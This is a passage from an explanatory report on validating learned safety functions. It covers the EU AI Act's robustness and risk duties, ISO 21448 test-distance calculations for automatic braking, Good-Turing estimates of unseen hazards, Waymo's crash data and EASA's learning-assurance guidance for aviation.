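- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended;
- estimate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after the system is on the market;
- adopt measures against the known and foreseeable risks.

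They must also judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The lift company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen Austrian visitors in Germany. Whether it could have foreseen a caller in a breathing mask is more debatable. If that risk was not reasonably foreseeable, the company has no duty to analyse it in advance, but would have to evaluate it once field data revealed it. This limit is sensible, but it gives a company some reason to argue afterwards that nobody could have foreseen a problem.

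Article 15 partly fills this gap because its robustness requirement is not limited to foreseeable conditions. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers can use backup or fail-safe plans. For example, an ordinary alarm button that works independently of the recogniser would probably protect users who speak in an unforeseen way better than any number of accent tests.

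Article 15 of the Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, without defining an appropriate level of robustness. A provider could use ISO's performance-drop test as part of its evidence, but passing it would not by itself establish compliance.

### Harmonised standards

Companies can gain more legal certainty from a harmonised standard, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies to support a law. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the standard's reference is published in the EU's *Official Journal*. Before publication, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. An authority can still challenge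 the presumption, but the company doesn't have to justify its whole method from the beginning.

ISO/IEC 24029-3 does not give this presumption. Its closest European counterpart is at an early stage. A joint draft on accuracy and robustness finished its committee stage in May 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the project page of Serbia's standards institute (ISS). The two subjects have since become separate projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the robustness project, which is Part 5 of the prEN 18229 series.

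The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is further along. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC submitted it to their members for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers hazards, foreseeable misuse, testing, residual risk and information gathered after sale. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The lift company would therefore choose its own acceptable number of unanswered calls under prEN 18228 and its own acceptable drop under ISO/IEC 24029-3. An assessor could check that the company had set and justified both numbers, but neither draft gives a value to compare them with.

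Other drafts that went out for comment in May 2026 cover cybersecurity (CEN's *prEN 18282*) and logging (CEN's *prEN 18229-1*). By July, the committee had published a standard on quality management, EN 18286, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Quality management can help a company test consistently, but it does not determine how well a recogniser must perform on Austrian speech.

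### Postponed dates

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

If the company sells the first lift of a certain model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This helps manufacturers, but a learned recogniser can become outdated even if its design stays the same. If retraining counts as a significant change, the company may have a reason to avoid it and keep an old recogniser that no longer suits its users.

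### Cars, aircraft and machines

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which fall under laws listed in Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in those products, such as the rules for classification and for some real-world tests. Articles 9 and 15 are not among them, so the maker of a stop-sign detector has no direct duty under Article 15 to show that the detector is robust.

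The European Union expects the laws for the exempt sectors to adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", so the exemption is not meant to be permanent. For aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components. This lets the Commission adapt the requirements to aircraft, but it is a weaker duty than having to apply them. Until the rules for each sector change, makers of cars and aircraft will depend mainly on existing sector law and on standards such as ISO 21448.

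The Omnibus also moved machinery, including the stamping press with a camera, to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law that reflect those in the AI Act, including the ones on risk management and robustness. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, press makers can gain a presumption of conformity by following the AI Act's harmonised standards, once the Commission has listed them.

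## ISO 21448 and the distance an automatic brake must be driven

An automatic emergency brake can fail by missing an obstacle or by braking when there is none (false braking). ISO 21448 uses false braking to show how to set a validation target, a value fixed before testing that the evidence must reach. The target here is the distance that test cars must drive without false braking. Driving millions of kilometres on ordinary roads also exposes a car to situations that nobody listed in advance, about as often as customers will meet them, whereas the tests of the stop-sign detector and the speech recogniser started from listed conditions. The calculation of the distance is in an informative annex, so manufacturers can follow the standard and use another method.

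### From hazard analysis to release

Engineers first specify the function, then use a hazard analysis to consider how the brake could make the car behave wrongly, whatever the cause. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that they can drop a behaviour from the analysis only if each resulting hazard is generally controllable or harmless. False braking must stay in the analysis because the driver behind may be unable to stop in time. The engineers therefore set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they consider reasonable.

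The engineers next look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. In an example from ISO's 2019 text, the brake uses radar, and manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans can return echoes that look like an obstacle. The engineers respond by limiting how hard or how long the car brakes. These limits also help in unknown situations, because a short false braking is less dangerous whatever caused it. A second example in the text sets 340 milliseconds as the longest acceptable false braking. If the deceleration builds up at that example's limit of 15 metres per second squared every second, the car loses only about 3 km/h in that time. The same limits can weaken the brake when there is a real obstacle.

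The engineers then plan their tests, starting with the scenarios they know. In the radar example, they had removed every known cause of false braking except a moving drinks can, which they accepted on the assumption that a can rarely rolls in front of a car. The assumption is plausible, but ISO gives no figure for how often this happens.

After testing unknown scenarios as well, the engineers review all the evidence and recommend whether to release the function. Under the 2019 text, they could recommend acceptance, rejection or conditional acceptance. Conditional acceptance was for a function that had behaved hazardously in tests but whose makers could still argue that the risk was reasonable. The 2022 edition requires field monitoring after release, which includes checking whether the estimate of the residual risk was accurate.

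### Clause 11: evidence about unknown scenarios

Clause 11 requires makers to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criterion. They must produce validation results for these scenarios and a risk evaluation. ISO (2022) gives two examples of a validation target: no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a specified number of hours, or one hazardous behaviour of a given severity in a given number of parking manoeuvres.

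The 2019 version of the clause lists twelve methods, including long drives, fleet tests, comparison with existing systems, worst-case analysis, and random inputs such as flipped camera images or false radar targets. Makers choose among them, justify the amount of testing, and explain why the inputs represent actual use.

Engineers find problems more slowly by driving on ordinary roads than by searching for them deliberately, but road driving produces a rate they can compare with the acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues therefore use road driving as their baseline for evaluating the residual risk.

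### How often the car may brake for no reason

The example starts from the principle that a car with the brake should not expose people to more rear-end collisions than a car without it. Suppose cars in a country drive 500 billion kilometres a year and have 500,000 rear-end collisions. That is an average of one collision per million kilometres, so the brake may make at most one error in that distance. Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO recommends using the highest estimate of the distance and the lowest estimate of the collisions, which makes the limit stricter. Makers can also add a safety factor.

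This limit is too strict in one respect, because many false brakings harm nobody. It can also be too loose, because the brake will not prevent every collision that would happen without it. If the brake prevented 40% of them and each permitted false braking caused a new one, there would be 1.6 collisions per million kilometres instead of one. Betschinske and colleagues suggest another factor to correct for this.

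A maker whose cars only just met the limit would still see false braking regularly. If 100,000 cars each drove 12,000 kilometres a year, they would cover 1.2 billion kilometres and brake for no reason 1,200 times.

### Deriving three million kilometres

The example assumes that false brakings follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. Let A be the accepted rate and τ the test distance. A brake exactly at the limit makes Aτ errors on average over that distance, and the probability that it makes none is e^(−Aτ). The testers choose τ so that this probability equals a small number α:

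e^(−Aτ) = α, and therefore τ = −ln(α) / A.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 3.0. If the accepted rate is one error per million kilometres, test cars must drive 3.0 million kilometres without an error. Twenty cars that each cover 500 kilometres a day would take 300 days to drive that distance.

The testers can also decide in advance to allow one error. The probability of at most one error is e^(−Aτ) × (1 + Aτ). This falls to 0.05 when Aτ is 4.74, so the test distance becomes 4.7 million kilometres. The longer test is less likely to reject a good brake.

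| True rate of false braking per million km | Passes 3.0 million km with none | Passes 4.7 million km with at most one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 99.9% |

A brake ten times better than required fails the shorter test about one time in four. Its makers may then want to keep driving to 4.7 million kilometres and apply the more lenient rule. If this is allowed, a brake exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out such extensions.

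The 95% means that a brake whose error rate is at or above the accepted rate would pass at most one test in 20. It is not the probability that a brake that passed is good enough.

The standard does not require any particular confidence level. ISO notes that at 63% confidence the distance is simply one divided by the accepted rate, or 1 million kilometres here. A brake exactly at the limit would pass that test 37% of the time, which seems far too often for a safety function. Going from 63% to 99% multiplies the distance by 4.6. (Readers who look up the formula in the standard will find −ln(1 − α), because ISO uses α for the confidence itself.)

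### What the formula assumes

The first assumption is that errors occur independently. Suppose that a particular manhole cover triggers the brake, and that each driver who meets such a cover passes it ten times. The errors then come in groups of ten. A brake at the limit, with an average of one error per million kilometres, has only one group per 10 million kilometres. It therefore has a 74% chance of driving 3.0 million kilometres without an error and passing the test, compared with one in 20 if errors were independent.

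The formula also assumes a constant error rate. It still holds if the rate differs between roads or seasons, provided the test includes each in the right proportion, because only the total expected number of errors matters. It is a greater problem if the rate rises after the test, for example because a radar ages or road builders start using a new kind of steel barrier.

The test routes must represent actual use. If all the errors happen on metal bridges, and these make up 2% of customers' driving but 0.5% of the test, the cars must drive four times as far as on representative routes to provide the same evidence. ISO's 2019 example specifies 50% of driving by day, 35% at night and 15% at dusk, along with shares for six types of weather. This breakdown helps with light and weather but doesn't cover bridges, so manufacturers still have to know which other conditions matter or choose routes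 varied enough to include them by chance.

Finally, the brake must stay the same throughout the test. If engineers fix an error after 2 million kilometres, that distance counts only for the old version. ISO suggests that makers define beforehand which events restart the distance count. It also warns that after an early error they may need to drive more than the original distance to reach the same confidence.

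### Counting harm instead of braking

Makers can shorten the drive considerably by taking into account that most false brakings harm nobody. Three things must happen before one does: another car must be close enough behind, its driver must fail to avoid a collision, and the collision must be severe enough to count. The standard divides the accepted rate of harm by the probability of each:

accepted rate of false braking = accepted rate of harm / (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)).

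Suppose another car is close behind in 50% of false brakings, its driver hits the braking car in 20% of those cases, and half of those collisions are severe enough to cause harm. Then 5% of false brakings lead to a harmful collision. If the makers accept one harmful collision per million kilometres, they can accept 20 false brakings over that distance, or one per 50,000 kilometres. The test distance therefore falls from 3.0 million kilometres to 150,000.

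Engineers can estimate the middle probability by simulation. In ISO's 2019 example, two cars travel at the same speed, the front one brakes at up to 0.9 g, and the computer draws the gap and the following driver's reaction time from known distributions. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, 14 metres apart, and brake equally hard until they stop, the following car uses up 12.5 metres of the gap when its driver reacts in 0.9 seconds. If the driver takes 1.2 seconds, the car needs 16.7 metres and hits the one in front.

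The shorter distance is only as reliable as these three numbers. If each is really twice the estimate, harm will be eight times as frequent as the makers accept. Betschinske and colleagues note that the calculation leaves out the confidence in each number, and that the numbers may depend on the system. For example, a brake that mostly misreads metal bridges in busy cities would have a car close behind it more often than the average for all driving suggests.

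Splitting the rate seems justified where makers have good traffic data, but it changes what the test covers. At one false braking per 50,000 kilometres, a typical driver would experience one about every four years. Some drivers might switch the brake off, and the formula does not include the collisions the brake would then fail to prevent.

### Ten ways to cut the distance

Betschinske and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, which funded the work, examined ten ways to reduce road testing. They rated each on four criteria, including the two shown below: whether the results remain valid and whether the method is ready to use. They stress that the ratings are subjective.

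| Approach | How it shortens the drive | Validity | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the accepted rate | Allows for false brakings that harm nobody | Medium to good | Good |
| Splitting the error | Counts a more frequent event that comes before it | Medium to good | Medium to good |
| Redundancy | Tests independent channels against looser targets | Medium | Good |
| Less certainty | Lowers the confidence or safety factor | Poor | Good |
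| Sequential testing | Evaluates the data continuously | Medium | Good |
| Bayesian statistics | Adds knowledge from earlier systems | Poor to good | Poor to good |
| High-yield routes | Concentrates on roads where errors are likely | Poor | Poor |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near-errors | Poor to good | Medium |
| Virtual road testing | Adapts old recordings to a new car | Medium | Poor |
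| Scenario-based testing | Replaces distance with chosen scenarios | Medium | Medium |

The error can be split because an automatic brake first predicts a collision and then decides whether to act. False predictions are much more common than false brakings. Suppose engineers have recordings of 20,000 false predictions from earlier cars, and the new software would not have braked for any of them. They can then be 97.5% confident that it brakes for fewer than one in 5,400 false predictions. To stay below one false braking per million kilometres, the new car may make at most one false prediction every 184 kilometres. If its actual rate is one every 1,000 kilometres, about 5,000 kilometres of driving are enough to show with 97.5% confidence that it meets this limit. The combined confidence is then at least 95%.

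The new car needs less driving, but at one false prediction per 1,000 kilometres, collecting the 20,000 recordings took 20 million kilometres of earlier driving. Engineers also have to show that the old recordings contain the same mixture of false predictions that the new car will produce. Betschinske and colleagues identify this as an open problem.

Extreme value analysis also uses this kind of information. Engineers measure how close the car came to braking falsely, fit a statistical distribution to the closest cases, and extrapolate to estimate how often it would actually do so. In studies of collisions, this method needed much less driving than counting crashes, but the results depended heavily on how closeness was measured. The method seems better suited to errors that build up gradually than to unknown situations. For example, a new kind of steel plate might produce a strong false echo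 at once, without any near-errors to extrapolate from.

Changing the statistical method can also reduce the calculated distance without adding any evidence. In Bayesian statistics, engineers start with a probability distribution for the error rate and update it as the cars drive. A flat starting distribution gives the same 3.0 million kilometres. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near zero, gives 1.9 million. Both figures assume that the cars make no errors. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat distribution until there is an accepted way to incorporate earlier knowledge.

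Sequential testing lets testers evaluate the data as they arrive and continue after an error without breaking the rules. But for a good brake that makes no errors, it is rarely shorter than the ordinary test. For it to be shorter at 99% confidence, testers would have to accept that it may fail to approve a brake of the intended quality more than 92% of the time.

Many developers expect to rely on scenario-based testing, in simulation or on a test track, but they still need data from real roads to judge whether their set of scenarios is complete. Any description of a scenario will also probably leave out something that could affect a camera or radar. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace road testing, although makers could combine several to reduce the amount needed.

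### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Makers can use the same drive to estimate how much they have not seen. The method dates from the Second World War, when, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts, Alan Turing and I. J. Good were working on the Enigma cipher. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new type is

number of types seen exactly once / number of observations.

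Suppose the cars record 3,000 false collision predictions in 3 million kilometres, and engineers sort them by cause, such as a tunnel entrance or a manhole cover. If thirty causes appear exactly once, an estimated 30/3,000, or about 1%, of future false predictions will have a cause that the test never recorded.

This works because, if an engineer removes one record at random, its cause is missing from the rest only if that cause appeared once. This is true of 30 of the 3,000 records, so the removed record has a 1% chance of having a cause not found in the others. The next record from the road should have almost the same chance of showing a new cause, if it comes from the same kind of driving.

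At one false prediction per 1,000 kilometres, each car meets a cause missing from the test about once in 100,000 kilometres. A fleet that drives 1.2 billion kilometres a year would meet such causes about 12,000 times a year. The estimate does not cover how many of these encounters would make the car brake.

If another 15 causes appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the estimate a 95% range of about 0.5% to 1.5%. Engineers can also extend the method to causes with too few examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) sets a minimum number of examples and estimates the total probability of conditions below it. With a minimum of two, the calculation adds twice the number of causes seen twice, which gives (30 + 2 × 15)/3,000, or 2% of false predictions.

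The estimate depends on how engineers sort the records. If they use a few broad categories, such as "metal object", hardly any will appear only once, and the estimate will be close to zero. If they treat each place as a separate cause, almost every cause will appear only once, and the estimate will approach 100%. Engineers should choose the categories beforehand, preferably according to how the sensor responds. They should also count repeated passes over the same unusual bridge as one observation, since ten records of it would make a rare cause look common.

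The estimate covers only conditions that the cars could have met. If they never drive in snow, their records cannot show how snow affects the radar. Within these limits, Good-Turing is one of the few methods that can estimate how likely unknown situations are without a list of them, and it requires little more than careful records.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that developers can make a car safe by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing them, because there may be an extremely large number of rare surprises. Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical worlds. In both, a car has an unsafe surprise every million miles and its developers test it for a billion miles.

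In one world, there are 100 types of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the developers see each type about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the other world, there are 100,000 types, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. The same testing again reveals about 1,000 surprises, but these represent only 1% of the types. After the developers fix them all, the car has a surprise every 1.01 million miles, barely better than the original rate of one every million miles.

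This objection applies to repairing failures one at a time, not to measuring their total rate. A brake that covers 3.0 million kilometres without an error has passed the same test whether it has 100 possible types of error or 100,000. The objection matters when engineers fix the errors found in one drive and assume, without a second drive, that the brake has improved.

The Good-Turing estimate can help distinguish the two cases. With 100 types, almost none of the 1,000 surprises will be the only one of its type, so the estimate is near zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the surprises will be the only ones of their type, and the estimate is 99%. But a good brake produces too few errors for this comparison. Even with only 100 types, three surprises will all be of different types 97% of the time. Developers therefore need to count more frequent events, such as false predictions, and hope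 that their causes are distributed similarly.

Koopman did not claim to have measured which world is real, and put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide. Koopman's 2018 post on this argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, recommends generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations. For example, engineers who see the brake react to a drinks can could test other light metal objects. In a later article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" for driverless cars. A remote operator can help a stationary car deal with a strange obstacle, but cannot intervene in false braking that lasts a second.

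### Whether testing can ever be enough

A test of 3.0 million kilometres is expensive but possible. However, halving the accepted rate doubles the distance required. Butler and Finelli (1993) considered the very low failure rates required of aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, the same formula requires 3.0 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the test would still take 34 years.

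They also rejected running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because showing that the programs rarely fail together requires as much testing as the original problem.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If engineers know only that a system has worked for a certain time, it has about a 50% chance of working for that long again. A brake with 3 million error-free kilometres would therefore have about a 50% chance of another 3 million, and a 9% chance of another 30 million.

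Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the argument to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so developers would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their cars were no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Industry documents partly avoid this calculation. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a 2024 draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested that cars which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. That amount of testing is practical but is not derived from the risk.

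### Conservative Bayesian replies

Developers usually know more about a system than its test distance, for example from simulation, design reviews and earlier products. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao et al., 2019) uses this knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate with the least favourable distribution that fits those beliefs.

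Suppose the engineers are 90% confident, before the drive, that the brake makes no more than 0.1 errors per million kilometres, and claim nothing else. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is just above the accepted maximum of 1. The odds that the brake is acceptable start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each error-free million kilometres multiplies the odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5, so the cars need to drive only 0.83 million kilometres without an error.

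If the engineers start with 50% confidence, the starting odds are 1 to 1 and the cars must drive 3.3 million kilometres, more than in the ordinary test. The method therefore reduces the required distance only when the earlier evidence is strong enough, and it shows how much the conclusion depends on that evidence.

This method is a good answer to the claim that test distance is the only evidence, but it is weaker for unknown situations. Engineers would have to justify their 90% for conditions they have not imagined, while simulations and reviews mainly cover conditions someone has already thought of. The strictest targets also remain impractical to test. If an aircraft maker needs to show one failure per billion hours, even a tenth of 342,000 years is far too long.

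### Waymo's 270 million miles

One part of the infeasibility argument is now weaker. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock had calculated. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

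The distance is ample for measuring injury crashes. If human drivers in the same places would have four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, and a reduction of 82% would leave 194. Allowing for chance, the true reduction would be between about 79% and 85%, provided the human figure is exact. The larger uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair, since Waymo made it and had to match human driving by place and type of road. But even if the true human figure were two per million, the reduction would still be 64%.

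The figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and with two, to 578 million. An average over all trips can also hide a particular weakness, such as the failures of Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones.

Waymo's evidence also came after release. Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could show before the public used their cars, and their calculation still holds for that question. Waymo drove most of its distance carrying passengers among other road users, who bore the risk while the company collected the evidence.

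### Mileage from different software versions

A company that operates driverless cars for years will update their software many times, so the total distance is spread over many versions. The pooled crash rate is an average over those versions, weighted by how far each has driven. We can use it to judge whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but a passenger tonight is more interested in how safe the newest version is.

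Suppose nine versions each drove 30 million miles. The first eight each had 0.72 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below a human rate of four, and the newest had three times as many. The pooled rate would still be 78% below the human rate, so an observer might not notice the change. Separate figures would show it clearly, with about 65 crashes for the newest version and about 22 for each earlier one.

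Even separate figures for each version would not help much with deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.33 deaths in 30 million miles, and a version three times as dangerous would still have a 37% chance of causing none. Companies can accumulate enough miles to measure such rare events only by pooling versions, and they must then argue that the versions are similar in the ways that matter.

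That argument is not automatically safe. ISO expects the average distance between errors to rise as engineers remove faults during development, and to fall when they add a new function. The pooled figure can therefore underestimate a system that has steadily improved or overestimate one that has just gained a new function. Betschinske and colleagues add that small changes to a system can significantly alter its behaviour.

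Engineers can partly avoid repeating the drive for an automatic brake by playing the recorded camera and radar data from the original 3 million kilometres to the new software and checking whether it would have braked. The recording remains realistic up to the moment of braking, which is enough to count false brakings. Betschinske and colleagues accept this as a substitute for a new drive when the software is the only change and engineers have validated the replay. A new or repositioned sensor requires new driving. The method is less suitable for a driverless car, because once the new software steers differently, the other road users in the recording no longer react to what the car does.

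A replay cannot contain situations that the original cars never met, so the maker still needs to watch the new version on the road. It could install the new version in part of the fleet first. In the example, about seven injury crashes would be expected in 10 million miles, and 22 would be a clear reason to stop the update. Even if the update made fatal crashes three times as frequent as they are among human drivers, there would probably be none in the same 10 million miles.

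## Aviation: EASA's guidance on data coverage and generalisation

Certification guidance for large aeroplanes allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, and a hazardous failure, which could kill a few of the people on board, about once in 10 million. Aircraft makers cannot prove rates this low by testing, as Butler and Finelli showed, so regulators judge software mainly by how engineers developed it. Regulators need to add to this approach for learned models.

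### From traced code to learning assurance

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. If any code does not implement a requirement, they have to justify or remove it. The amount of work depends on the development assurance level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level D is for software whose failure would have minor effects.

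Engineers can do all this for the program that runs a neural network, which mostly multiplies and adds, but not for the network's weights, because no requirement explains why one of a million weights is 0.37 rather than 0.41. The industry committee writing a new standard started from this problem. Its analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI.

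EASA's proposed addition is "learning assurance", which EASA sets out in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024). Developers gather evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. The work has seven main steps:

1. Write requirements for the model and its data, and define the conditions it must handle.
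2. Collect and label the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the type of model, the training method and the performance measures.
4. Train the model, using the validation set to compare versions.
5. Evaluate the chosen version on the test set.
6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and test it again there.
7. Check independently that the data and tests covered the stated conditions.

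Engineers usually draw software development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's guidance uses a W, with one V for training the network and a second for putting it on the aircraft's computer. The second V matters because developers often simplify a network to fit a smaller computer, which can change its outputs.

### The status of the rules

The concept paper is not binding, and EASA describes the paper's objectives as neither definitive nor detailed, but it can refer to them in individual certification projects. The objectives cover only models that stop learning before approval, and functions that assist a pilot or work under the pilot's full oversight.

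EASA is preparing formal rules and published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA explains that the proposal contains detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it is one way to bring those requirements into aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that consultation would last three months and that a second proposal, in 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's schedule for this phase runs to 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

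The proposed requirements are not tied to any particular technology, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, so developers will probably need an industry standard for the technical detail. That standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's project page, now gives its target date as 31 December 2026 instead of June, and lists a supporting document and a set of use cases for June 2027.

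### A camera that finds the runway

EASA developed the W-shaped process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software, and uses the company's landing camera as a worked example. The camera faces forward from a small aircraft, and a neural network locates the runway's four corners in each image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and its deviation from the correct path from these corners, and shows the result to the pilot on a display. The system works by day in good visibility, so the pilot can also look out of the window.

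*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and its flight tests for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In March 2021, with FAA researchers present, an experimental Cessna 182 made two flights and 18 approaches in Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues, who worked for Daedalean, report that the system performed well and that they understood the failures. Their report is research rather than FAA policy.

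EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system is used, and "operational design domain" (ODD) for the conditions in which the part containing the model is used. For the landing camera, the operational domain includes altitude, angle of descent, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds image brightness and contrast.

The ODD can be narrower than the operational domain. If the aircraft is allowed to land with 5 kilometres of visibility but the network works well only above 8, the developers can limit the ODD to visibility above 8 kilometres. Between 5 and 8 kilometres, the pilot has to land without the network's guidance, and something has to detect when visibility reaches the limit.

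Conditions such as "daytime" are harder to quantify. Low sun on a wet runway occurs in daytime, but it could make most of the image white. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving only limited guidance on this step, which goes from assumptions about the whole system to an ODD and evidence about the network. The criticism seems important because the developers judge their data against the ODD.

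### Completeness and representativeness

Data are complete if they cover the whole ODD. EASA suggests dividing each parameter into ranges, which divides the ODD into boxes, and counting the images in each box. Five ranges for each of the landing camera's eight parameters give 5^8 = 390,625 boxes. Many of these are impossible because height follows from distance and angle. For example, an aircraft 3 kilometres from the runway on a normal 3-degree descent is about 157 metres above it. Leaving out height reduces the number of boxes to 78,125. EASA's final check is much easier to meet because it requires performance results for every pair of parameters, which here means at most 700 pairs of ranges.

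Data are representative if developers drew them independently and in the right proportions. For simple parameters, EASA suggests standard statistical tests. Suppose 70% of real approaches are in clear weather, 20% in haze and 10% under cloud, while the shares in the test images are 72%, 19% and 9%. With 10,000 images, a chi-square test gives 20.7, which exceeds the usual limit of 6.0, so the data fail. With 100 images in the same proportions, it gives 0.2 and the data pass. Developers can therefore pass by having too little data to reveal a difference, and a large dataset can fail over a difference that hardly matters.

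The two properties also conflict, because a representative data set will usually leave the rarest boxes empty. Developers can add images to fill those boxes, but must then give the added images less weight when estimating performance in use.

Neither check covers everything in a picture. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list all possible backgrounds. Suppose an airport builds a solar farm whose long, dark rows of panels look like a runway. The height, weather and brightness can be ordinary, and every box can be full, even if no image in the data shows a solar farm. For such cases EASA describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that estimates whether a set of images comes from the intended distribution. It needs no labels, but developers have to test it on examples of unsuitable images, and they may not think to include solar farms.

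Daedalean collected images with the same source it would use in operation, had several people label and check the runway corners, and gave the test data to a separate group. It also divided the data by runway and landing, so that the network could not do well merely by recognising runways it had seen in training.

### What a generalisation bound promises

EASA asks developers for a generalisation bound. This is a limit on the gap between a model's measured error and its error in use, together with the probability that the limit holds:

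P(|error in use − measured error| < ε) > 1 − δ.

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. One kind of bound starts from the training error and allows for the model's complexity, because a flexible model can memorise its examples. In the version EASA gives, the gap is below

√((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training images. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of examples that this type of model could fit whatever labels they had. If d and n are both one million and δ is 1%, the limit is 0.83, or 83 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take about 50 billion images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

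Test data give a much better bound, because the network's complexity no longer matters once the network is fixed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error exceeds the measured error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is now the number of independent test samples. Setting this equal to δ gives

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, ε is √(4.605/20,000) = 0.015. A network that gets 2% of the test images wrong therefore has a true error below about 3.5%. ε shrinks slowly as the test set grows, so developers need 4.605/(2 × 0.0001²), or about 230 million samples, to reduce it to 0.0001.

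Hoeffding's inequality overestimates how many samples are needed to test a good network, because it also has to hold for bad ones, whose results vary more by chance. If a network makes no errors in testing, developers can use the same calculation as for the automatic brake and need far fewer samples.

| Gap to show with 99% confidence | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality | Samples if there are no errors |
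|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | 460 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 230 million | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 23 billion | 460,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 230 trillion | 46 million |

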